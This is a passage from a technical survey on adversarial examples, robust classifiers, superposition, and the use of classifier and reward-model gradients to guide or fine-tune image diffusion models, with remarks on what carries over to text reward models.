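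Ilyas and colleagues also tried to separate the two kinds of feature by building a "robust" and a "non-robust" training set. For the robust set they used a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which each step alters the training images to raise the loss and then teaches the network to classify the altered images correctly. For each original image, they took a different, randomly chosen photograph and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps, until the network's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to the original. The result kept the original's label. Any pattern that the network ignores should still come from the random photograph, and so should not help to predict the label. Repeating the procedure with an ordinary network produced the non-robust set, whose images mostly still resemble the random photographs. Ordinary training on each set gave these accuracies:

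| Training | Normal test images | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The same training method gave very different resistance to attack depending on the images, so the vulnerability comes at least partly from the data.

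### Objections and replies

The journal Distill published six comments on the paper in August 2019, with replies in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh suggested that the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary visible features. With random labels, visible features are initially uncorrelated with the label, so even a slight push toward the new class creates a correlation that a network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features and reached 23.5% on normal test images, more than twice the rate of guessing. The same test with the fixed rule gave 6.8%, below guessing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed rule to exclude this explanation, which makes the 43.7% result the better evidence.

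Goh also noted that the definition admits "contaminated" features, which add a meaningless, easily changed component to a robust and useful one. The reward in the earlier example, quality plus five times an artefact, is such a feature. The reply was that an attack on a contaminated feature flips only the meaningless component, so a new classifier would attach the useful component to the wrong label and fail on normal images. The actual classifiers succeeded, so contamination can't be the whole explanation for image classifiers, but reward models would need a similar test before anyone could assume the same of them.

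The comment *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructed attacks that contain no useful information. Nakkiran trained ten more classifiers from different starting weights. Each step of the attack raised the target classifier's score for the wrong class while raising the other ten classifiers' scores for the right one. These attacks fooled the target 99.3% of the time but carried over to a newly trained classifier only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the standard attack. A new classifier trained on the altered images, each labelled with a wrong class chosen by a fixed rule, learned to give the visible objects those wrong labels. Its accuracy on normal test images was 2.8%, compared with 33.2% for a classifier trained on images from the standard attack.

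Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when a robust classifier exists for the same data. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A network was also robust after one pass through the data, but once it had trained long enough to memorize the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 altered its answer for almost every test image. Preference data contain many contradictory judgements, so a reward model trained for too long could plausibly develop large, meaningless gradients in the same way.

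Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing a network's quirks would therefore not remove the problem. Nakkiran's result supports the more specific conclusion that the same network has both kinds of adversarial direction, and that the search method determines which kind an attacker finds.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how much attacks rely on quirks of one network rather than patterns that other networks also learn. They attacked one network and recorded how much the altered images changed the average output of four others with the same design. When the attack could change each colour value by only one brightness level, 64% of successful attacks moved that average by less than a tenth of the usual distance between the two classes. At eight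 levels, only 0.2% did. The smallest attacks thus relied mostly on quirks of one network, while larger ones used patterns that all five had learned. Attacks designed not to transfer were also easier to undo. A random combination of small crops, flips, rotations and colour changes restored the correct label for 86% of them, while 95% of standard attacks still worked.

Two studies weakened the claims about the robust and non-robust sets. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the sets without labels, for instance by having them fill in hidden patches or remove noise, and then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned. They also included ordinary training with labels, and compared the results with those from natural images. In the worst case among four training methods, the robust set gave 79% of the accuracy of natural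 images, and the non-robust set only 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training rather than generally informative descriptions of an image. That is compatible with the 2019 result, which concerned only label prediction.

The robust set also protects less than it first appeared. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained on it in the ordinary way had 2.0% accuracy under an attack of eight brightness levels, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Their analysis indicates that the network had built new non-robust features from the supposedly robust images. Cleaning the data was not enough because the features a network uses also depend on how it processes the data.

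### Gradients that draw recognizable objects

Adversarial training changes how a classifier's gradients look. Srinivas and colleagues credit Tsipras and colleagues with first noticing that robust classifiers have gradients that are "significantly more human-aligned". In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar and colleagues repeatedly adjusted an image along the gradient that raised the score of a chosen class, and obtained rudimentary images of that class even though the network had been trained only to classify.

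Kaur, Cohen and Lipton showed in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) that gradients can look meaningful without adversarial training. They found the effect with randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of the image, and named it perceptually aligned gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad tested the reverse direction in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2023). Training classifiers to have approximately aligned gradients made them more robust. The off-manifold theorem partly explains this, but it covers only very weak off-manifold noise, so alignment alone does not guarantee robustness to attack.

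These papers use the same term for two different properties. Ganz and colleagues mean that the gradient at a natural image highlights relevant parts of it, while Kaur and colleagues mean that following the gradient for many steps produces a recognizable object. The second property is more demanding because the gradient has to remain useful at every intermediate image. It is also the property a text optimizer would need.

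Ilyas and colleagues explain why adversarial training might have this effect with a model of two bell-shaped classes, centred at μ and −μ. If the features are independent, the slope of the ordinary classifier's score with respect to each one is the feature's mean divided by its variance, v. Adversarial training has approximately the effect of replacing v with

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where λ becomes smaller as the attacks become stronger. This adds proportionally far more to small variances than to large ones.

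Suppose a visible feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and a faint one has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0025. The faint feature is the better predictor, because its mean is two standard deviations from zero and the visible feature's is only one. With λ = 4, the effective variances become 1.46 and 0.28, with these results:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slope on the visible feature | 1 | 0.69 |
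| Slope on the faint feature | 40 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy without an attack | 98.7% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy under an attack of size 0.2 | 9.0% | 79.6% |

An attack of size 0.2 can move the faint feature from one class's mean to the other's, which is why the ordinary classifier collapses. The robust classifier's gradient points mainly toward the visible feature, so it would look more sensible to a person. But the faint feature was informative, unlike the artefact in the earlier example, and the robust classifier became easier to interpret by discarding most of that information.

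### Three regimes of robustness

Early work mostly judged alignment by looking at pictures. Srinivas and colleagues replaced this with a measurement. Ideally they would have compared a classifier's gradient with that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, but nobody has one for photographs. They used a diffusion model instead. If D(x, s) is the model's estimate of the clean image behind a noisy image x, where s is the standard deviation of the noise, then

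∇log p(x) = (D(x, s) − x) / s².

This gradient points from the noisy image toward the cleaned one. The comparison between the two gradients used LPIPS, which measures how similarly another neural network responds to two images. Earlier research had found that LPIPS agrees well with human judgements of similarity, but it is still a substitute for human raters, as the diffusion model is for the ideal classifier.

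They also needed to know which directions lie on the data manifold. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, supplied an estimate. They then trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with several methods, including penalties on the gradient's size and randomized smoothing, at many strengths, and measured how much equal amounts of noise along and away from the manifold changed the output. The methods produced the same three regimes:

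| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion model's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High, but falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than along the manifold | Roughly constant | Still high | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Very low | Falling | Drops sharply | Falling |

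Similarity also rose in adversarially trained classifiers for larger photographs. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, excessive training again lowered both accuracy and similarity. Srinivas and colleagues also placed an irrelevant letter "A" in images of handwritten digits. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training greatly increased the difference.

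The excessive regime arises when the off-manifold slopes are already nearly flat, because stronger training can then only flatten the slopes the classifier uses to tell a cat from a dog. Even the Bayes-optimal classifier changes its output when the evidence changes, so a more stable network must ignore some of that evidence. Srinivas and colleagues therefore suggest that training should not aim for more robustness than the Bayes-optimal classifier has.

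Robust classifiers also tend to be less confident. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports confidence of 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, while standard networks often reach 95% or more. Researchers still choose robust classifiers when they need a usable gradient. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses them to explain classifications and cites the off-manifold account as a reason. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses them to guide an image generator.

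### Superposition as an explanation

Recent work has looked for the cause inside the network. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. If concept i has direction vᵢ and activation aᵢ, then reading concept j from the hidden layer gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every i other than j.

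Interference is the sum of what other active concepts add to a concept's reading because they overlap with it. It stays small on natural inputs because few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If a concept overlaps by 0.2 with each of 100 unrelated concepts, activating each of those by only 0.05 raises the first concept's reading by 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1. The change to the image would look like static, since the 100 concepts have nothing in common except that overlap.

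Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which are meant to decompose a layer's activity into a few separate concepts. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately in robust networks than in non-robust ones. In the last stage, images altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's concepts as normal images did. Both results fit the hypothesis, but reconstruction error is an indirect measure of superposition.

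Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the most damaging input change for small networks with known concept directions, then compared it with the change a gradient attack found. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the hidden layer had enough dimensions for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the input features were independent, and 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way. This offers a mechanism for the transfer that Ilyas and colleagues attributed to shared features.

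The prediction also worked for image classifiers, though less well as the hidden layer grew. When ten classes were compressed into two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted how attacks affected the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. In networks without a deliberate bottleneck, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 because the networks then used fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but have not shown that it is necessary. Neither study tested whether less superposition makes gradients look more meaningful to people, so the link between superposition and perceptual alignment remains a conjecture.

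### What carries over to preference scores

All of these experiments used images or artificial data, and none used a preference model. The argument about predictive features should carry over to preference models, because the preference loss, like the classification loss, falls whenever the network uses a pattern that predicts the label. A reward model's gradient may therefore point toward a pattern that does distinguish chosen from rejected responses, even if no reader would value it. A transfer test could catch quirks like the ones Nakkiran constructed, but probably not this kind of pattern.

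Reward models probably need a limit on robustness too. Adding the word "not" can make a correct answer wrong, and a reward model that barely reacts to such a change has lost information it needs. Falling accuracy on held-out preference pairs would be one sign that robust training had gone too far.

Adversarial training is harder to transfer to text. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a change of two brightness levels, so researchers know the right label for every altered image. Swapping a word can make a response better or worse, so someone has to judge the new response before it can be used as training data. The measure of alignment also has no reference gradient to compare against, because language models do not learn a density gradient between tokens.

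The superposition results may apply to a reward model's hidden layers, which represent many concepts in a limited number of dimensions. But Stevinson and colleagues predicted attacks on image classifiers from overlaps between the output directions of different classes, and a reward model has only one output direction. To predict attacks on a reward model in a similar way, researchers would first have to identify which internal concepts overlap with that direction.

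Being able to recognize what a gradient shows means less for a reward model than for an image classifier. People decide what counts as a dog by looking, so a gradient that adds a recognizable muzzle and ears points toward what the label "dog" refers to. A reward model's gradient might favor readable words such as "certainly" and "comprehensive" without improving the answer.

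## Steering image generators with classifier gradients

Even a robust classifier's gradient produces only rudimentary images on its own. Classifier guidance adds the gradient to each step of an image generator, and the generator makes the images realistic. In the combined objective discussed earlier, the generator is the reference model and the log-probability of the desired class is the reward.

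### Deriving the guided step

A diffusion model learns from images mixed with random noise. If x₀ is a clean image and ε is Gaussian noise, the noisy image at step t is

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε,

where αₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. A network learns to predict ε from xₜ. Generation starts from pure noise and repeatedly replaces xₜ with a slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁. At each step, the network's prediction gives the mean μ of a Gaussian distribution with a small variance Σ, and the sampler draws xₜ₋₁ from it.

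Suppose the image should belong to class y. By Bayes' rule, the sampler should draw from

p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, y) ∝ p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) · p(y | xₜ₋₁).

The first factor is the ordinary denoising step, and the second is a classifier's probability for the class, given a noisy image. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, treat the logarithm of the second factor as a straight line near μ, with slope g = ∇log p(y | x). In one dimension, the logarithm of the product is then

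−(x − μ)² / 2Σ + (x − μ) · g = −(x − μ − Σg)² / 2Σ + constant.

This is a Gaussian with mean μ + Σg and the same variance. Guidance therefore changes the denoising step only by shifting its mean along the classifier's input gradient.

In practice, a guidance scale s multiplies the shift, giving sΣg. Since s · ∇log p(y | x) is the gradient of log p(y | x)ˢ, a scale above 1 widens the ratios between the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.9 and another 0.5, guidance favours the first by a factor of 1.8 at scale 1 and about 357 at scale 10. The scale plays the same role as 1/β in the earlier objective.

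Two approximations get worse as the scale s grows. The first treats the classifier as a straight line near the mean of the denoising step. With a variance of 0.04 and a slope of 3, scale 1 shifts the mean by 0.12, or 0.6 standard deviations of the step. Scale 10 shifts it by six standard deviations, where the straight line may no longer describe the classifier. The second treats the sharpened distributions at different noise levels as consistent with each other. This is not exactly true, because adding noise to a sharpened distribution gives a different result from sharpening a noisy one.

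### Image quality at different scales

Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on the same kind of noisy images that the diffusion model processes. Their main quality measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares how Inception-V3, an image classifier, responds to generated and real images. Lower values are better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of real ones. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region of generated ones, so it measures variety. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at 256 × 256 pixels, they obtained these results:

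| Generator | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without class labels | None | 26.2 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without class labels | 1 | 33.0 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without class labels | 10 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With class labels | None | 10.9 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With class labels | 1 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With class labels | 10 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

At scale 1 without labels, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50% for the intended class, but the images did not look like that class to Dhariwal and Nichol. Scale 1 would have produced correct samples if the generator and the classifier had both been exact, so at least one of them was not. At scale 10, the classifier's probability rose to nearly 100%, and the images, such as those of Pembroke Welsh corgis, became recognizable. Dhariwal and Nichol concluded that they could raise the scale tenfold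 without producing adversarial examples.

For the generator that already received labels, scale 10 gave a worse FID than scale 1 because the images became too similar. This generator's best FID was 4.6, which was better than the 6.95 of BigGAN-deep, a leading generator of an older type. The result helped establish diffusion models as the better method.

### The adversarial objection

Guidance might improve these scores by fooling Inception-V3, the network used to compute them. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, observed that following a classifier's gradient is also how one attacks a classifier, and that FID depends on a classifier. The Inception Score does too, since it rewards images that Inception-V3 classifies confidently. The guiding classifier was a different network, so adversarial patterns would have to transfer from it to Inception-V3, as they often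 do between image classifiers. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, calls the classifier's term in the guided update the "adversarial gradient".

Ho and Salimans answered the objection by removing the classifier. Bayes' rule gives

∇log p(y | x) = ∇log p(x | y) − ∇log p(x),

and a diffusion model can estimate both terms on the right. They trained one network to predict noise with the class label, and hid the label from it in a fraction of the training examples, usually 10% or 20%. During generation, the sampler uses the prediction

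(1 + w) · ε(x, y) − w · ε(x),

where w is the guidance strength. This pushes the image toward what distinguishes its class from images in general.

At 128 × 128 pixels, the best FID was 2.43, at w = 0.3, compared with 2.97 for classifier guidance with about the same number of steps. But each step requires two passes through the diffusion model, and with half as many steps the best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than classifier guidance. Stronger guidance involved the same trade-off as before. As w increased from 0 to 4, the Inception Score rose from 82 to 421, while FID worsened from 7.3 to 21.5 and the colours became oversaturated.

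The experiment shows that guidance can improve these scores without a classifier's gradient. Classifier guidance may still have improved them by exploiting adversarial features rather than by producing better images, since two methods can reach similar scores in different ways. Ho and Salimans also point out that the difference between two noise predictions is generally not the gradient of any function, so their sampler cannot be a gradient attack on a classifier.

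### A robust classifier for noisy images

Kawar and colleagues kept the classifier and tried to improve its gradient through adversarial training. They could not use an existing robust classifier because it would not have been trained on the noisy intermediate images. Their training procedure adds a random amount of noise to a photograph, then alters the result by up to seven gradient steps meant to make the classifier fail. It stops early if a step succeeds, then trains the classifier to give the altered image the correct label. Spread evenly, the whole alteration would change each colour value by less than one brightness level. Stopping early is crucial because taking all seven steps on an already noisy image could overwhelm the classifier at the start of training.

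They used the robust classifier to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's label-aware generator at 128 × 128 pixels:

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Guidance with the robust classifier improves FID only slightly over ordinary guidance, and FID is also open to the adversarial objection, so the human comparison is better evidence. Raters saw 200 pairs of images, each with the same class and random seed, and chose the image that was more realistic and closer to the class name. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest expressed no preference. The robust classifier won the majority vote in 61.5% of pairs and lost it in 31.5%. Where ordinary guidance did better, its images mostly had better lighting, colour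 saturation or focus.

Some of this preference may reflect stronger guidance rather than a better direction. A larger guidance scale also raises precision and lowers recall, and raters who see one pair at a time cannot notice a loss of variety. Kawar and colleagues used a scale of 1 for the robust classifier, the best they found, and 0.5 for the ordinary one, following Dhariwal and Nichol. They regard the value of 1 as agreeing with theory, but their generator was already conditioned on the class. If the networks were exact, such a generator would need no guidance, and scale 1 would be equivalent to scale 2 on a generator without labels.

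Adversarial training also mattered in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*. The paper trained a classifier to distinguish a generator's intermediate images from those on paths that end in real photographs, and the sampler followed the classifier's gradient toward the latter. Without adversarial training, the gradients were unstable and additional corrections helped inconsistently. The full method lowered FID on CIFAR-10 from 4.34 to 3.47. A network that learned the density gradient directly did slightly better, at 3.37, which favours learning the direction over differentiating a score.

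### Classifiers that have seen only clean images

Most available image networks learned from clean photographs, and retraining each one on noisy images would be costly. Training-free guidance uses them unchanged. It estimates the finished image from the current noisy one,

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε(xₜ)) / √αₜ,

scores this predicted clean image and, like Guo and colleagues' method, passes the gradient back through the diffusion model.

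Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, explain why classifiers trained on clean images are more exposed to adversarial gradients than those trained on noisy images. Suppose a loss always lies between 0 and C but can change arbitrarily steeply. Averaging it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ limits its slope to C · √(2/π) / σ. With C = 1, the limit is about 1.6 when σ is 0.5 and about 80 when σ is 0.01, so noise smooths the loss most in the early steps of generation, when the image is noisiest. Treating a noise-trained classifier as such an average is an idealization, but a classifier trained on clean images has no comparable limit on its slope.

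They illustrated the difference by following classifiers' gradients for 1,000 steps from random backgrounds, without a diffusion model. The noise-trained classifier produced shapes resembling a cock and a goldfinch, while ResNet-50, a standard network for clean photographs, produced nothing recognizable. With a diffusion model added, ResNet-50's loss for "indigo bird" could fall low even when the guidance had failed.

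Their main remedy is to average the gradient over about ten copies of the predicted clean image with random shifts, cut-outs, and changes of size or colour. An adversarial pattern that depends on exact pixel positions tends to cancel out, while a bird's shape survives. Adding noise would also work, but would need an impractical number of copies. They also use the Polyak step size, which adapts the length of each step to the size of the gradient. This speeds up convergence but does not correct a wrong direction.

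Shen and colleagues tested the two changes together by generating images from captions. They guided the generator with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption, and scored the results with a larger version of CLIP. Their images scored 27.7, compared with 25.9 for the best earlier method. This test is only partly independent of the guide, because the two versions of CLIP probably share weaknesses. None of the methods could reliably follow phrases such as "left to" or "below", which CLIP handles badly, and changing the gradient cannot supply information that the scorer lacks. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that adversarial gradients "cannot be fully eliminated without training".

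### How much the gradient changes between steps

A guidance gradient can also fail by changing direction so often that its effects cancel. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) measured this with artificial images of four kinds of sports ball on a white background, comparing a classifier trained on clean images with one trained on noisy images. The paper calls the second classifier "robust", although it had no adversarial training. On noisy images, the clean-trained classifier was right 27% of the time, little better than guessing, while the noise-trained one was right 64% of the time.

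At each denoising step, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the current guidance vector and the previous one. It stayed high for the classifier trained on noisy images but was close to zero for the one trained on clean images, as it would be for random vectors with that many dimensions. They then tried to remedy this by scoring the predicted clean image and by passing the gradients through Adam, an optimization method that averages recent gradients and rescales them.

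| Treatment of the gradient | Noise-trained: accuracy | Noise-trained: FID | Clean-trained: accuracy | Clean-trained: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 26.6 | 15.6% | 126.5 |
| Predicted clean image | 81.3% | 38.1 | 39.1% | 103.3 |
| Adam | 92.2% | 26.6 | 15.6% | 127.5 |
| Both | 78.1% | 34.5 | 85.9% | 24.3 |

Accuracy here is the share of finished images that the guiding classifier itself assigns to the intended class. The untreated clean-trained classifier reached only 15.6%, so its gradient usually failed even to fool the classifier itself. Adam alone made the gradients steadier but didn't improve the results, because averaging uninformative gradients doesn't make them informative. Scoring the predicted clean image made the gradients more informative, and adding Adam then greatly improved accuracy. Both changes lowered accuracy with the noise-trained classifier, whose gradients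 were already good. Each figure comes from only 64 images, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, 2025) repeated the comparison on photographs of faces, with classifiers for the attribute "female". To measure how sensitive each classifier's gradient was, they added the same noise to each photograph at two adjacent strengths and divided the change in the gradient by the change in the image. The clean-trained classifier's gradient was far more sensitive than the noise-trained one's. Scoring the predicted clean image restored much of the clean-trained classifier's lost accuracy and made its gradient less sensitive, but still more sensitive than the noise-trained classifier's.

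A moving average that gives 99% of its weight to past gradients closed most of the remaining gap. Such an average always changes slowly, so its steadiness is weak evidence that it points the right way. The generated images are more informative. Their FID against real photographs of the target class fell to 13.9, better than the noise-trained classifier achieved at any scale Vaeth and colleagues tried. On larger faces, the guiding classifier assigned more than 99% of the results to the target class. Vaeth and colleagues describe male faces as only slightly altered, toward "what the classifier believes are female features". The FID for the target class improved there too, so the changes were probably not purely adversarial, but the 99% rate exaggerates how much change a person would see.

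### Natural-looking images that fool the classifier

In most of these failures, the image looked wrong or the guidance had little effect. A generator can also produce a convincing picture of the wrong thing. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) suggest in *NatADiff* that this happens because the diffusion model pulls each sample toward natural images while the classifier pushes it toward the nearest region that the classifier assigns to the target class. Small regions of adversarial examples lie imperceptibly close to natural images, so a sample in one of these regions looks natural and is also classified as the target.

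Attackers can exploit this. In an earlier method called adversarial classifier guidance, the attacker prompts the generator for one class, such as a burger, and uses a classifier's gradient to steer the image toward another, such as a banana. The resulting images differ little from those generated without the classifier.

NatADiff adds a second influence. It steers the generator partly toward the prompt "banana and burger", so that the picture acquires visible features of the wrong class. It also averages the classifier's output over random image transformations, as Shen and colleagues recommend, here to make the attack carry over to other classifiers. If an attempt fails, it tries again with stronger settings. Collins and colleagues tested both methods with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the generator and ResNet-50 as the guide, choosing the wrong class whose name was closest in meaning to the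 right one:

| Images | Misclassified by ResNet-50 | Misclassified by eight other classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 5.3% | 3–11% | 58.0 |
| Adversarial classifier guidance | 99.9% | 30–44% | 50.2 |
| NatADiff | 99.3% | 45–72% | 51.4 |

Both sets of adversarial images were closer by FID to ImageNet's validation photographs than the ordinary photographs were, so a test of naturalness would not have flagged them. Agreement between classifiers also offered limited protection. NatADiff's images fooled even an adversarially trained ResNet about 65% of the time, perhaps because different networks learn the same shortcuts, such as treating an ocean background as a sign of a shark.

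The rates for the other classifiers probably overstate the transfer somewhat. They include ordinary mistakes on generated images, and they assume that each picture still shows the class in the original prompt, which is less certain when NatADiff mixes in features of another class. When Collins and colleagues used a large vision transformer as the guide instead and chose target classes at random, they found that visible artefacts inflated the success rate. The earlier method's 99.9% is harder to dismiss, because its images barely changed.

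## Training image generators on the gradients of human-preference models

Training an image generator on the gradient of a human-preference model is the closest existing counterpart to following a text reward model's gradient. The preference model learns from people's choices between two images, with the same loss as its text equivalent. Because images are continuous, the gradient can pass from the score through the pixels into the generator. Tejaswi and colleagues point out that sampling tokens breaks this path in a language model. Gaps between tokens therefore cannot explain any failures in the image setting.

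### From the score back to the generator's weights

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a preference model of this kind on 136,892 comparisons between images generated for the same prompt. The model agreed with human choices in 65.1% of new comparisons, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other.

Suppose a generator with weights θ produces an image x, and R is its score. By the chain rule,

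∇θ R = (∂x/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂R/∂x.

The last factor is the input gradient, which has one component for each of the 786,432 colour values in a 512 × 512 image. A policy gradient would use only the single number R.

The generator produces x in about 50 denoising steps, each of which is a pass through a large network. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimate that differentiating through all of them in the ordinary way would take about a terabyte of memory. They reduced this to about 15 gigabytes by freezing the generator and training only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to its layers, and by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them.

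Three methods differ mainly in how many steps the gradient passes through:

- **ReFL**, from Xu and colleagues, stops at a random point in the last ten of 40 steps, predicts the finished image from there and differentiates through that one step. Predicted images receive uninformative scores in the first 15 steps and fairly reliable ones after step 30.
- **DRaFT**, from Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, always scores the finished image and differentiates through all 50 steps or only the last K. A variant called DRaFT-LV uses the last step but averages over several noisy copies of the image.
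- **AlignProp**, from Prabhudesai and colleagues, draws the number of steps at random between 0 and 50 for each update.

The generator filters the gradient, much as the denoiser does in guidance. In the earlier example with reward slopes of 1 on quality and 5 on an artefact, suppose a simple generator computes quality as z₁ and the artefact as 0.1 × z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are random noise. The reward's gradient with respect to the noise is then (1, 0.5), and a step along it changes quality and the artefact in a ratio of 1 to 0.05, the same 20-to-1 mixture that the reference distribution gave. Training the weights filters the gradient similarly, because an update can only make changes that the network can readily produce. This filtering protects less, however, because training also changes the generator that provides it.

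### Gains according to people and other scorers

People preferred the tuned generators to the originals in two studies. Xu and colleagues had annotators rank images for 466 prompts from real users, and Prabhudesai and colleagues collected 500 answers from crowd workers for each question. The second study also included DDPO, a reinforcement learning method that treats each denoising step as an action and uses only the reward model's score, not its gradient.

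| Tuned generator | Compared with | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 58.8% overall |
| AlignProp | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.2% on quality, 65.6% on match to the prompt |
| AlignProp | ReFL | 71.2% on quality, 65.0% on match to the prompt |
| AlignProp | DDPO | 82.4% on quality, 63.6% on match to the prompt |

Training on the gradient also took much less data and time. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that AlignProp was 25 times more data-efficient than DDPO and took 48 minutes to reach a score that DDPO reached in about 23 hours on the same hardware. Clark and colleagues trained image generators to score well on a predictor of aesthetic ratings, on which DDPO scored 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. They report that DRaFT was more than 200 times faster, so it may have needed only a few hundred queries to reach that score.

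These comparisons do not show which method gives better images at a given score, because DDPO had changed its generator much less than AlignProp had by the time raters compared them. Both methods optimized HPSv2, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on 798,090 human choices. On new prompts, DDPO raised the score from 2.86 to only 2.93, while AlignProp raised it to 3.32.

Clark and colleagues' results suggest how far an HPSv2 score can rise beyond the range in which it was tested. On HPSv2's original scale, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.270 and the best untuned generator they compared scored 0.279. Tuning with DRaFT-LV raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's score to 0.354, a gain about nine times the gap between those two generators. HPSv2 was trained on images from untuned generators, so its scores for the tuned model's images are extrapolations. Clark and colleagues describe those images as overfit to the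 scorer, with less variety and less photographic realism.

Training on a second preference model, PickScore, raised the HPSv2 score to only 0.287, about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. Some improvement transferred, although both scorers are fine-tuned versions of the same network. A generator trained on a mixture of scorers showed more direct signs of improvement. Given the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", it almost always drew that scene, while the original generator did so less than half the time.

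### Collapse, and what limits it

With longer training, the images usually became worse as the score rose, a pattern called overoptimization. When Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic score, every method they tried first improved the images and then produced nearly identical ones. Generators trained on preference models also added detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

The gradient could also produce adversarial images. Clark and colleagues trained a generator to draw a mouse that ResNet-50 would classify as a cat. The animals mostly kept their shape but acquired cat-like fur, and a person would still not call them cats. Unlike the static in ordinary adversarial examples, the fur was visible and related to the target class, as one would expect if the generator filters the gradient.

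Truncating the gradient limits how much it can grow as it passes back through the denoising steps. If each step enlarged it by 20%, 50 steps would enlarge it about 9,000-fold. Clark and colleagues measured such growth and found that gradients through more than 30 steps were nearly perpendicular to the gradient through the last step alone. After equal training, the HPSv2 score was 0.347 when the gradient passed through one step, 0.350 through five and 0.303 through all 50. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that backpropagating through every step made the generator draw the same image for every prompt within two epochs, and that randomizing the number of steps prevented this.

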